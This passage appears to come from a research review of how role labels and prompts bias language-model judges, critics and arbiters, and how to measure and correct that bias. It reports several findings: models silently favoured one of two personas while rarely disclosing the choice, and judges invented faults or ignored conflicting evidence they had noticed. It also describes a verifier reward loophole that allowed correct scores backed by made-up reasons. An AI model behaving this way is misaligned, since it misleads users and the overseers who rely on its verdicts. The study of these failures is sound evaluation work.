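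Some of this pull is unavoidable, because a drawing that deserves a 0 can only receive a score that is correct or too high. A conventional image model trained on these drawings made errors towards the middle on 25.6% of them, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. So GPT-5 does seem to avoid extreme scores, but less than you would think from its error rate alone. Showing it 30 scored examples raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. GPT-5 had no dispute to settle here, so a middling score from an arbiter needn't be an attempt to please two parties.

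### Taking a side when the evidence is mixed

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied the opposite mistake, again with AVeriTeC claims. The test included 150 claims that the collection labels as conflicting. Each judge received the evidence that human fact-checkers had gathered, which covered both sides. The prompt described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, told the judge not to reduce such cases to one side, and gave three worked examples. Mistral Small 4 still took a side on 21.3% of these claims, GPT-5.6 Terra on 29.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30.0% and gpt-oss-120b on 48.0%.

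Xu then checked whether the judges had missed the conflict. In a new conversation that didn't mention a verdict, each judge saw the same claim and evidence and had to say whether there was material evidence on both sides, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time. (The other two judges often failed to report a conflict even in cases that they had themselves labelled conflicting, so Xu excluded their results.)

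Another test gave a similar result. The judges had to list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and in 18 of those cases its own list included evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 33, and its list included evidence for the other side in 23 of them.

But a good judge also overrules evidence whenever the other side is much stronger. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. AVeriTeC labels the claim as conflicting, while a panel of three older models labeled it refuted. Many careful readers would probably agree with the panel. The true error rates could be lower, because nobody has established how reliable the "conflicting"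 labels are. Xu planned a human review but didn't complete it.

The judges also took a side on about 9 to 29% of the 35 claims labelled "not enough evidence". They therefore seem to give too few neutral verdicts, whether the evidence is mixed or missing.

Majority voting can override a correct neutral verdict. Xu examined 27 conflicting claims on which the panel of older models took a side. All three judges chose that side in 14 of them, and in the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had given a neutral verdict. Letting a single "conflicting" vote decide the verdict cut side-taking from 18.7% to 10.0%, but also cut accuracy on the one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

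### Judging questions that have no agreed answer

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) used questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, answered about 900 of these questions and could say that the matter was debatable. The models then acted as judges in two settings. In one, they compared two short texts that defended opposite answers, and in the other, they read a three-round debate. They could declare a tie in both.

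All five models were less neutral when comparing two texts than when answering the questions themselves. Debate judges were usually less neutral too, although Llama 3.1 8B called more ties on questions about social norms. When judges scored each text separately on a scale from 0 to 10, the change in neutrality depended on the type of question, and all the models became more neutral on ambiguous language puzzles.

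This is weaker evidence than it looks that a judge's role makes models take sides, because the task also changed. As answerers, the models classified a question as debatable or not, while as judges they compared two texts on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. One essay on live music can be better than another even if the question has no right answer, so choosing a winner may have been the correct response to the prompt.

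Radharapu and colleagues also conclude that judges stick to the stance they already held, whichever models are debating. Their main evidence is that the share of ties depended on the judge and hardly at all on the debaters. This shows that each judge has its own threshold for calling a tie, but not that it picked the side it would have chosen anyway, because a judge could call ties at a steady rate and still choose winners on the strength of their arguments.

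### Compromises that lean to one side

A verdict can sound like a compromise and still favour one party. In the surveyors' dispute, an arbiter might choose 170 and say that it took both estimates into account, even though that figure gives 70% of the weight to the less reliable surveyor.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing personas in one prompt, such as a buyer and a seller, with equal authority and no rule for settling conflicts. The models answered 20 questions for each pair. Another model classified how each answer dealt with the conflict and placed it on a scale from −2 (fully one persona) to +2 (fully the other).

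In 45% of the answers, the model followed one persona and dropped the other, and in 30% it compromised. Of the 4,348 answers classified as compromises, 35% were not at the midpoint. The compromises were most uneven between the buyer and the seller, where 62% favoured the buyer and only 30% were at the midpoint. Half of the questions were written to favour one persona and half to favour the other, so the questions are unlikely to explain this imbalance.

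The models rarely told the user that they were making a choice. They acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, but stated it in only 22% of their ordinary answers. The wording of the prompt changed the form of the compromise much more than its actual lean toward either persona. Presenting the personas separately ("As A... As B...") led to more answers with a separate part for each, while blending their traits led to more one-sided answers.

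These models were reconciling instructions, not settling a dispute between other parties, but the same check would be useful for arbiters. Researchers who only count how often an arbiter says it is compromising will miss any tendency to favour one side.

### Mediators have a different job

A mediator aims for agreement, so compromise is often a sign of success. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested AI mediators with an argument over a basketball jersey. The buyer says the wrong jersey arrived and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. In 164 disputes, people played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. A GPT-5 system mediated some, untrained people mediated others, and the rest had no mediator.

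The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Sellers also expressed less negative emotion after the AI's messages, but not after the human mediators' messages. When the two parties cared about different things, the AI seemed to help them reach deals with a higher combined value, though the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = .056). Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

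A trade-off differs from splitting the difference. If the buyer mainly wants a refund and the seller mainly wants the bad review removed, a full refund in return for removing the review gives each what matters most to them, while a half refund with the review left up might satisfy neither. The AI could look for such trade-offs because it saw how much each party valued each issue.

The mediator also never had to decide whether the seller had sent the right jersey. A judge would have to, and if the listing clearly matched the jersey, proposing a partial refund just to avoid conflict would be splitting the difference. Hale and Gratch told the AI to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, so its suggestions followed those instructions and aren't evidence of a stereotype about mediators. A developer who calls a fact-checking model a "mediator" might still get more compromise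 than the evidence justifies, but none of these experiments tested the effect of that label on its own.

### Why do the results conflict?

The two fact-checking studies conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues counted claims with other labels that were wrongly judged "conflicting", while Xu counted claims labelled conflicting on which the judge took a side. One judge can make both mistakes. Mistral Small 4 took a side less often than Xu's other judges. It recognised 72% of the conflicting claims but also called 18% of the one-sided claims conflicting, which gives it a sensitivity to conflict (d') of about 1.5. At that sensitivity, the two kinds of claim overlap so much that changing its threshold for calling a claim conflicting would mostly replace one kind of mistake with the other.

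The available labels strongly affect how often an arbiter takes a side. When Xu removed "conflicting", leaving "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", one older model took a side on 84% of the conflicting claims and the panel did so on 89%. With the fourth label and the detailed prompt, the panel took a side on 18.7%. But DebateCV and Xu's main test both offered the "conflicting" label, so the label's availability can't explain the difference between them.

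The prompt also affects how often judges take sides. When Xu's prompt named the four verdicts without explaining them, the four newer judges took a side on 59 to 64% of the conflicting claims, compared with 21 to 48% under the detailed prompt. Xu's paper contradicts itself on whether the detailed prompt also produced more false reports of conflict, so we can't tell whether it made the judges better at recognizing conflict or just more likely to answer "conflicting".

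The form of the evidence may explain more of the difference. Xu's judges read the evidence directly. DebateCV's Moderator also read a speech for each side, and it wrongly answered "conflicting" twice as often as the same model did without a debate. Radharapu's debate judges also read opposing speeches and still tended to choose a winner, but they had to decide who had argued better, whereas the Moderator had to decide whether the claim was true.

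Some of the difference could also come from the choice of model. The tendency of DebateCV's Moderator toward neutral verdicts may come partly from its model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was the most neutral of the five models that judged debates in Radharapu and colleagues' experiment. Xu's judges were newer models, and the rate of side-taking varied more than twofold even among them under the same prompt.

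Training that rewards agreeableness might encourage a model to compromise, while training that rewards only correct answers might encourage it to guess, since admitting uncertainty is then rewarded no more than a wrong answer. Xu mentions the second possibility but didn't test it. DebateCV shows that a fairly small amount of training can change the habit. However, only 195 of its 3,068 training claims were labelled conflicting, so the Moderator may simply have learned that conflict is rare. If so, it would take sides too readily on a collection of claims where conflict is common.

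## Testing for role effects and reducing them

Most of the experiments on reviewers, critics and arbiters changed the role together with the instructions, the required output or even the model. Anyone with a hundred or more pairs of sound and flawed work can run a test that separates the effect of the role from the effects of these other changes.

### A test of labels and tasks

Each pair consists of a sound piece of work and a copy with one planted flaw, such as a working program and the same program with a bug. One model judges every item under all 12 combinations of four role conditions and three task demands. The prompt either assigns no role or says "you are a reviewer", "you are a critic" or "you are a mediator". It asks for a verdict only, a verdict and a list of faults, or a verdict and a corrected version. Each combination gets its own d' (sensitivity) and c (criterion). There are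 no parties to mediate between, so the "mediator" label tests whether the word alone softens a verdict.

Every prompt should request the verdict in the same words, and before any list of faults, so that the list can't influence the verdict. The temperature should stay fixed, since Cacioli found that it affects both d' and c. Each label should also be tested in several wordings, which Jin and Chen acknowledge their experiment lacked.

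It also helps to test a placebo label. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether labels on summaries sway a judge, and one condition used a credible but uninformative badge. The equivalent for role effects is an irrelevant role, such as "you are a librarian".

Some models are biased toward answering "No", so testers should ask "Is this work sound?" in half the prompts and "Is this work flawed?" in the other half, much as Dong and colleagues reversed their questions. The average of the criteria measured with the two questions is the model's real threshold, and half the difference between them is its bias toward the word.

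Repeated runs show how much verdicts vary by chance. Chen and colleagues ran every cell three times. Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts differed across the three runs in about 1% of cases, and MiniMax M2.5's differed in 16.8%. Margins of error should depend on the number of programs, not the number of verdicts, because three verdicts on one program are evidence about only that program.

With 100 pairs, the margin of error for the neutral judge in the first section's example would be about ±0.2 on c and ±0.4 on d'. Using 400 pairs would halve both. The items also need to be hard enough that the model sometimes misses a flaw, or the test can't measure d' properly.

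| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The critic label lowers c even when the prompt asks only for a verdict, and the placebo doesn't | The label alone has an effect, probably through a role-stereotype prior |
| Asking for faults or a fix lowers c equally under every label | The task demand has an effect and the role has none |
| The critic label lowers c only when the prompt also asks for faults | The label changes how the model interprets the task |
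| Every label moves c, including the placebo | Having a persona matters, but not which one |
| A label lowers d' by more than its margin of error | The role may make the judge less discerning, though bell curves of unequal width can also cause a small drop |
| No cell differs from the others by more than the noise | Any role effect is smaller than the test can detect |

If the critic label does lower c, the researcher can investigate why by telling the model, in every cell, that half of the items are flawed. Laubrock's models reacted strongly to statements like this. If the gap between "critic" and no label then shrinks, the label probably served as a hint about how common flaws are. If the gap stays, imitation becomes more plausible.

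### A test for arbiters

An arbiter test needs disputes in which the strength of the evidence varies. Dong and colleagues' FlipAct offers a way to analyse the results. It scores each situation from −3 to +3 by how much an action would help, and fits a curve to the model's answers. For a dispute between A and B, let s be the strength of the evidence, from −3 (strongly for B) to +3 (strongly for A). The share of verdicts for A is then roughly

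$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(s - \tau_A)}}$$

The slope *a* measures how closely the verdicts follow the evidence, and τ_A is the evidence strength at which the arbiter rules for A half the time. A second curve gives the corresponding threshold for B, and verdicts for neither side mostly fall between the two thresholds. If the arbiter rules for A above +1 and for B below −1, this neutral zone is 2 points wide. If calling the arbiter a mediator widens the zone to 4 points, the label makes it rule for neither side more often.

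The test should include strong and weak evidence on each side. The models tested in FlipAct responded to whether an action would help but hardly at all to how much, and none answered yes reliably more often when the benefit was +3 than when it was +1. An arbiter that behaved the same way would rule for a side as readily on a slight advantage in evidence as on an overwhelming one.

Each dispute should also be run twice, with the order of the parties swapped the second time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had models compare pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. An order effect this large could easily hide a role effect.

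When the verdict is a number, the test can change one party's position while keeping the facts fixed, as Bloom did with human arbitrators. For example, if an employer lowers its pay offer from 3% to 1% and nothing else changes, an arbiter that lowers its award by one percentage point is splitting the difference.

### Checking the criticism

The most reliable remedies give the judge new information. Jin and Chen's Fix-guided Verification Filter does this for code. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the program's description. There are four possible outcomes:

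- If both versions pass and behave the same, the fix was unnecessary and the filter accepts the program.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also accepts the program.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the extra tests may be demanding too much. The filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the first verdict stands.

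The table shows the results on HumanEval, in per cent, for the prompt that asks for a verdict, an explanation and a fix.

| Model | False alarms before | False alarms after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 23.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0 | 8.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 | 27.4 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small | 50.0 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

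The filter made the judges more lenient and also improved their sensitivity. Claude's d' rose from about 2.17 to 3.23, and its c moved from −0.99 to −0.25. GPT-4o's d' rose from about 2.20 to 2.76.

The tests probably account for most of the filter's benefit. In both cases where the filter overturns a rejection, the original program has passed the tests, so a developer with good tests could run them without asking a model. When the tests are weak, the filter lets bugs through. On QuixBugs, whose tests are often shallow, the miss rate rose by 2.5 percentage points for four of the five models.

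The filter reviews only rejections, so it can't catch bugs in code the model has accepted. Gemini's small drop in misses must therefore have another cause, perhaps variation between runs. Jin and Chen don't report how much computation the filter takes, but each reviewed rejection requires the extra tests, test runs for two programs and up to two more judgements.

An older system, which Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, built for statistical models, turns each criticism into a significance test. A language model writes a short program that computes some statistic, T, which the statistical model may get wrong. The system then simulates many data sets from the statistical model and calculates

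$$p = \frac{\text{number of simulated data sets with } T \text{ at least as large as in the real data}}{\text{number of simulated data sets}}$$

A very small p-value means that the statistical model would rarely produce data like the real data, so the criticism is probably right. Testing many criticisms makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so the system requires a smaller p-value for each. With 24 criticisms and an overall limit of 5%, each needs a p-value of about 0.2% or less.

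In one example, the statistical model predicted radon levels in homes but ignored which floor the reading came from. The data also contained two irrelevant columns. Five of the system's 20 criticisms passed the test, and four of those correctly identified the missing floor variable. An ordinary AI critic's comments often led to revisions that added every available column.

In further tests, the rate of false alarms closely followed the chosen significance threshold, so the user can set the critic's strictness directly. At any given rate of false alarms, the system also found more real problems than a standard check of the mean and variance. But the system works only for models that can generate data to compare with reality, so it can't test a complaint that an essay is shallow.

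### Moving the threshold

If a role has made a judge too strict, the simplest remedy is to move its threshold back. The judge gives each item a score instead of a yes or no, and people label a sample of items as sound or flawed. The developer then picks the cut-off that produces the least serious errors overall on the labelled sample. This method and pushing a model's activations towards leniency on every item both change only how strict the judge is, not how well it distinguishes sound items from flawed ones.

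When the two kinds of error have different costs, the ideal criterion under the simple bell-curve model is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{\text{share sound} \times \text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{share flawed} \times \text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

If 10% of the work is flawed, the ideal threshold c for the first section's judges (d' = 1.68) is +1.3 when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. It falls to 0, the neutral judge's threshold, when a miss is nine times as bad. The harsh judge's threshold of −0.64 is right when a miss is about 26 times as bad. That may be true of a safety check, but it won't be true of comments on a student's essay.

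Chen and colleagues calculated a similar figure for the checkers that became stricter when the assistant gave a detailed account of its work. The checkers' miss rate fell by 1.4 percentage points and their false alarm rate rose by 21. When half the recommendations are flawed, the added strictness is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one in ten were flawed, a miss would have to do about 135 times as much harm.

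Calibration works only if the scores help distinguish correct judgments from wrong ones, and a model's stated confidence may not. In the same experiment, Gemma 3 27B reported an average confidence of 75.6 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a sound recommendation and 91.3 when it correctly accepted one. The figures for Qwen3-Next-80B were 94.4 and 94.9, so a cut-off based on its confidence would be almost useless.

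A threshold is specific to the model, the prompt and the kind of work, so one chosen for code reviews shouldn't be reused for essays. Developers should recalibrate it after every model update.

### Changing the prompt

Prompts that ask for faults should make clear that there may be none, and should use neutral wording such as "Is this program correct?" instead of "What is wrong with this program?" If the original wording presupposed faults, these changes should reduce the model's bias toward reporting them. There is little reason to expect the model to get better at telling faulty work from sound work, because the changes give it no new information about the work.

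Telling a reviewer that it may find nothing wrong isn't enough by itself. Jin and Chen's full prompt let a model accept a program and stop, yet GPT-4o still rejected most of the correct programs. The AI reviewers of *Nature*-family papers were also allowed to raise no criticisms but always raised some, though those papers may well have had real faults.

Jin and Chen suggest making a critic quote the requirement the code violates and give an input that makes it fail. They didn't test this, but it makes a false alarm easier to spot, because a developer can run the example. The method would suit code and maths better than work whose faults are a matter of degree.

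A prompt can improve sensitivity by presenting the evidence more clearly. Once each review was labelled with its restaurant, Chen and colleagues' checkers raised far fewer false alarms and still caught at least 94.7% of flawed recommendations in every condition.

Another approach is to have the judge record its evidence before it gives a verdict. In Tapwal and colleagues' method, the judge writes notes with quotations, which are then locked. It scores the work from those notes alone, and only then chooses a winner. They tested this on five small models comparing two summaries. The judges first saw false labels saying which summary came from a language model, and then the true ones. After the correction, the judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts with an ordinary prompt, but only 5 to 22% with locked notes.

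This would be a promising defence against role labels too, but most of the tests used two paraphrases of the same summary, so the right answer was a tie. A judge that always declared a tie would have got all of those tests right. The method may therefore have made the models more likely to call a tie without making them better at comparing summaries. The study also reports no margins of error.

### Changing the judge

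In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of prompting AI judges to reduce their own bias, using Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. One warns the judge about a specific bias before it starts. The other, self-debiasing, has the judge check its finished verdict for signs of the bias and then decide again.

The tests covered seven biases, including preferences for longer answers, confident wording and impressive citations. Self-debiasing improved the results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. Gemma's accuracy on the length-bias test rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. Self-debiasing may have worked better than self-critique, which spoiled many right answers in other experiments, because the judge was looking for a bias rather than a mistake.

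The early warning worked better against fake citations. Of the 106 such cases that Claude initially got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing corrected 28. In many of the others, Claude identified the citation as invented but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

It isn't clear how much of this is better judgement. When testing citations, confident wording and formatting, the researchers always added the feature to the wrong answer and removed it from the right one. A judge that marked down every answer with a citation would have scored perfectly on the citation test, even though that is also a bias. Yin and colleagues also didn't test roles or strictness. If developers warn a critic that critics reject too much, they should test the warning on both sound and flawed work, because it may only make the critic more lenient. Self-debiasing also takes more compute because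 it requires extra passes.

Training can go further by penalising invented faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to list the problems in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Rewarding only the score left a loophole, because the model could give a flawed proof the right low score for made-up reasons. They therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. The reward became

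$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the three parts are multiplied, a correct score earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the analysis a zero. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate, though equal accuracy can hide a change in strictness. The meta-verifier also graded the analyses' quality, so the rise may partly reflect the model learning to get high grades from it.

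A meta-verifier can also filter out doubtful criticisms. *CAPE* (2025), which uses one in both ways, reports that critics invented issues 19% of the time without it and 4% with it. Such a filter will also delete some valid criticisms, so a fair test has to count missed faults as well as invented ones.

Training on correct verdicts can improve sensitivity, as it did for Dong and colleagues' models, but the improvement may not carry over to other material. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training to teach it to recognise AI writing. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it now tended to judge chat messages the wrong way round. A critic trained on short programs could similarly get worse at reviewing large ones.

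### Combining several judges

A panel of different personas cancels only the errors that its members don't share. Suppose three judges each reject 80% of flawed work and 20% of sound work. If their errors are independent, a majority vote rejects about 90% of the flawed work and 10% of the sound work, which raises d' from 1.68 to about 2.5. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

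Giving one model a harsh, a neutral and a lenient persona and taking the majority verdict may achieve less than it seems to. If the personas differ only in their thresholds, the neutral judge rejects everything the lenient one rejects, and the harsh judge rejects everything the neutral one rejects. The majority verdict is then always the neutral judge's, which a single neutral prompt would have given for a third of the price.

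Feng and colleagues found that panels improved judges' consistency by up to 15%. Having a judge write its own marking criteria for each question reduced contradictions between the two orders by 16.1%. But a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, since a critic that rejects everything is perfectly consistent.

A panel can also be strict on purpose. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a proof checker that judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if every verdict is positive. If a single check catches 40% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, eight independent checks would catch 98% of the flawed proofs but reject 34% of the sound ones. Sensitivity would rise from about 1.4 to 2.5, and the criterion would move from +0.95 to −0.85. Eight runs of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain in sensitivity would be smaller. The rule suits proofs because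 a single error can invalidate one, but it would be a poor way to select conference papers.

### Correcting the total

Sometimes a developer only needs to know how much of the work is flawed. A biased judge can answer this if its error rates are known. Let r be the share of all work that the judge rejects and π the share that is really flawed. The rejections consist of flawed work that the judge caught and sound work that it rejected by mistake, so r = πH + (1 − π)F. Solving for π gives

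$$\pi = \frac{r - F}{H - F}$$

The harsh judge has an H of 0.93 and an F of 0.42. If it rejects 47.1% of the work, then

$$\pi = \frac{0.471 - 0.42}{0.93 - 0.42} = \frac{0.051}{0.51} = 0.10$$

So only 10% of the work is flawed, although the judge rejected almost half. The correction adjusts the total but not the individual verdicts, because it can't separate the judge's right rejections from its wrong ones. It therefore improves neither the judge's sensitivity nor its criterion.

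Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, using items that people have labelled to estimate H and F, and shows how to calculate the margin of error. The margin can be very wide. With 100 flawed and 100 sound items labelled, the harsh judge's estimate of 10% has a margin of about 17 points, even if the judge has rated an unlimited number of other items.

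Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from F, because most of the work is sound. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then collecting more of whichever kind would reduce the uncertainty most. With 190 sound items and 10 flawed ones, the margin shrinks to about 13 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 1,200 sound items.

The formula also fails when H and F are close together. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable, because the formula divides by a number near zero. For the automatic challenger in the section on debates, that number would be exactly zero.

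A very lenient judge can make defects seem much rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in the work of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge reported no defects in one set of conversations, but this was almost no help in estimating how many there were. If such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true share would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed error rates.

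Finally, the error rates have to hold for the work being judged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers make the same point, and assumed that the classifier's error rates, measured on pairs involving AI reviews, also held for pairs of human reviews. A role's label or task demands can change both H and F, so error rates measured on a "reviewer" shouldn't be used to correct the verdicts of a "critic", even if both are the same model.
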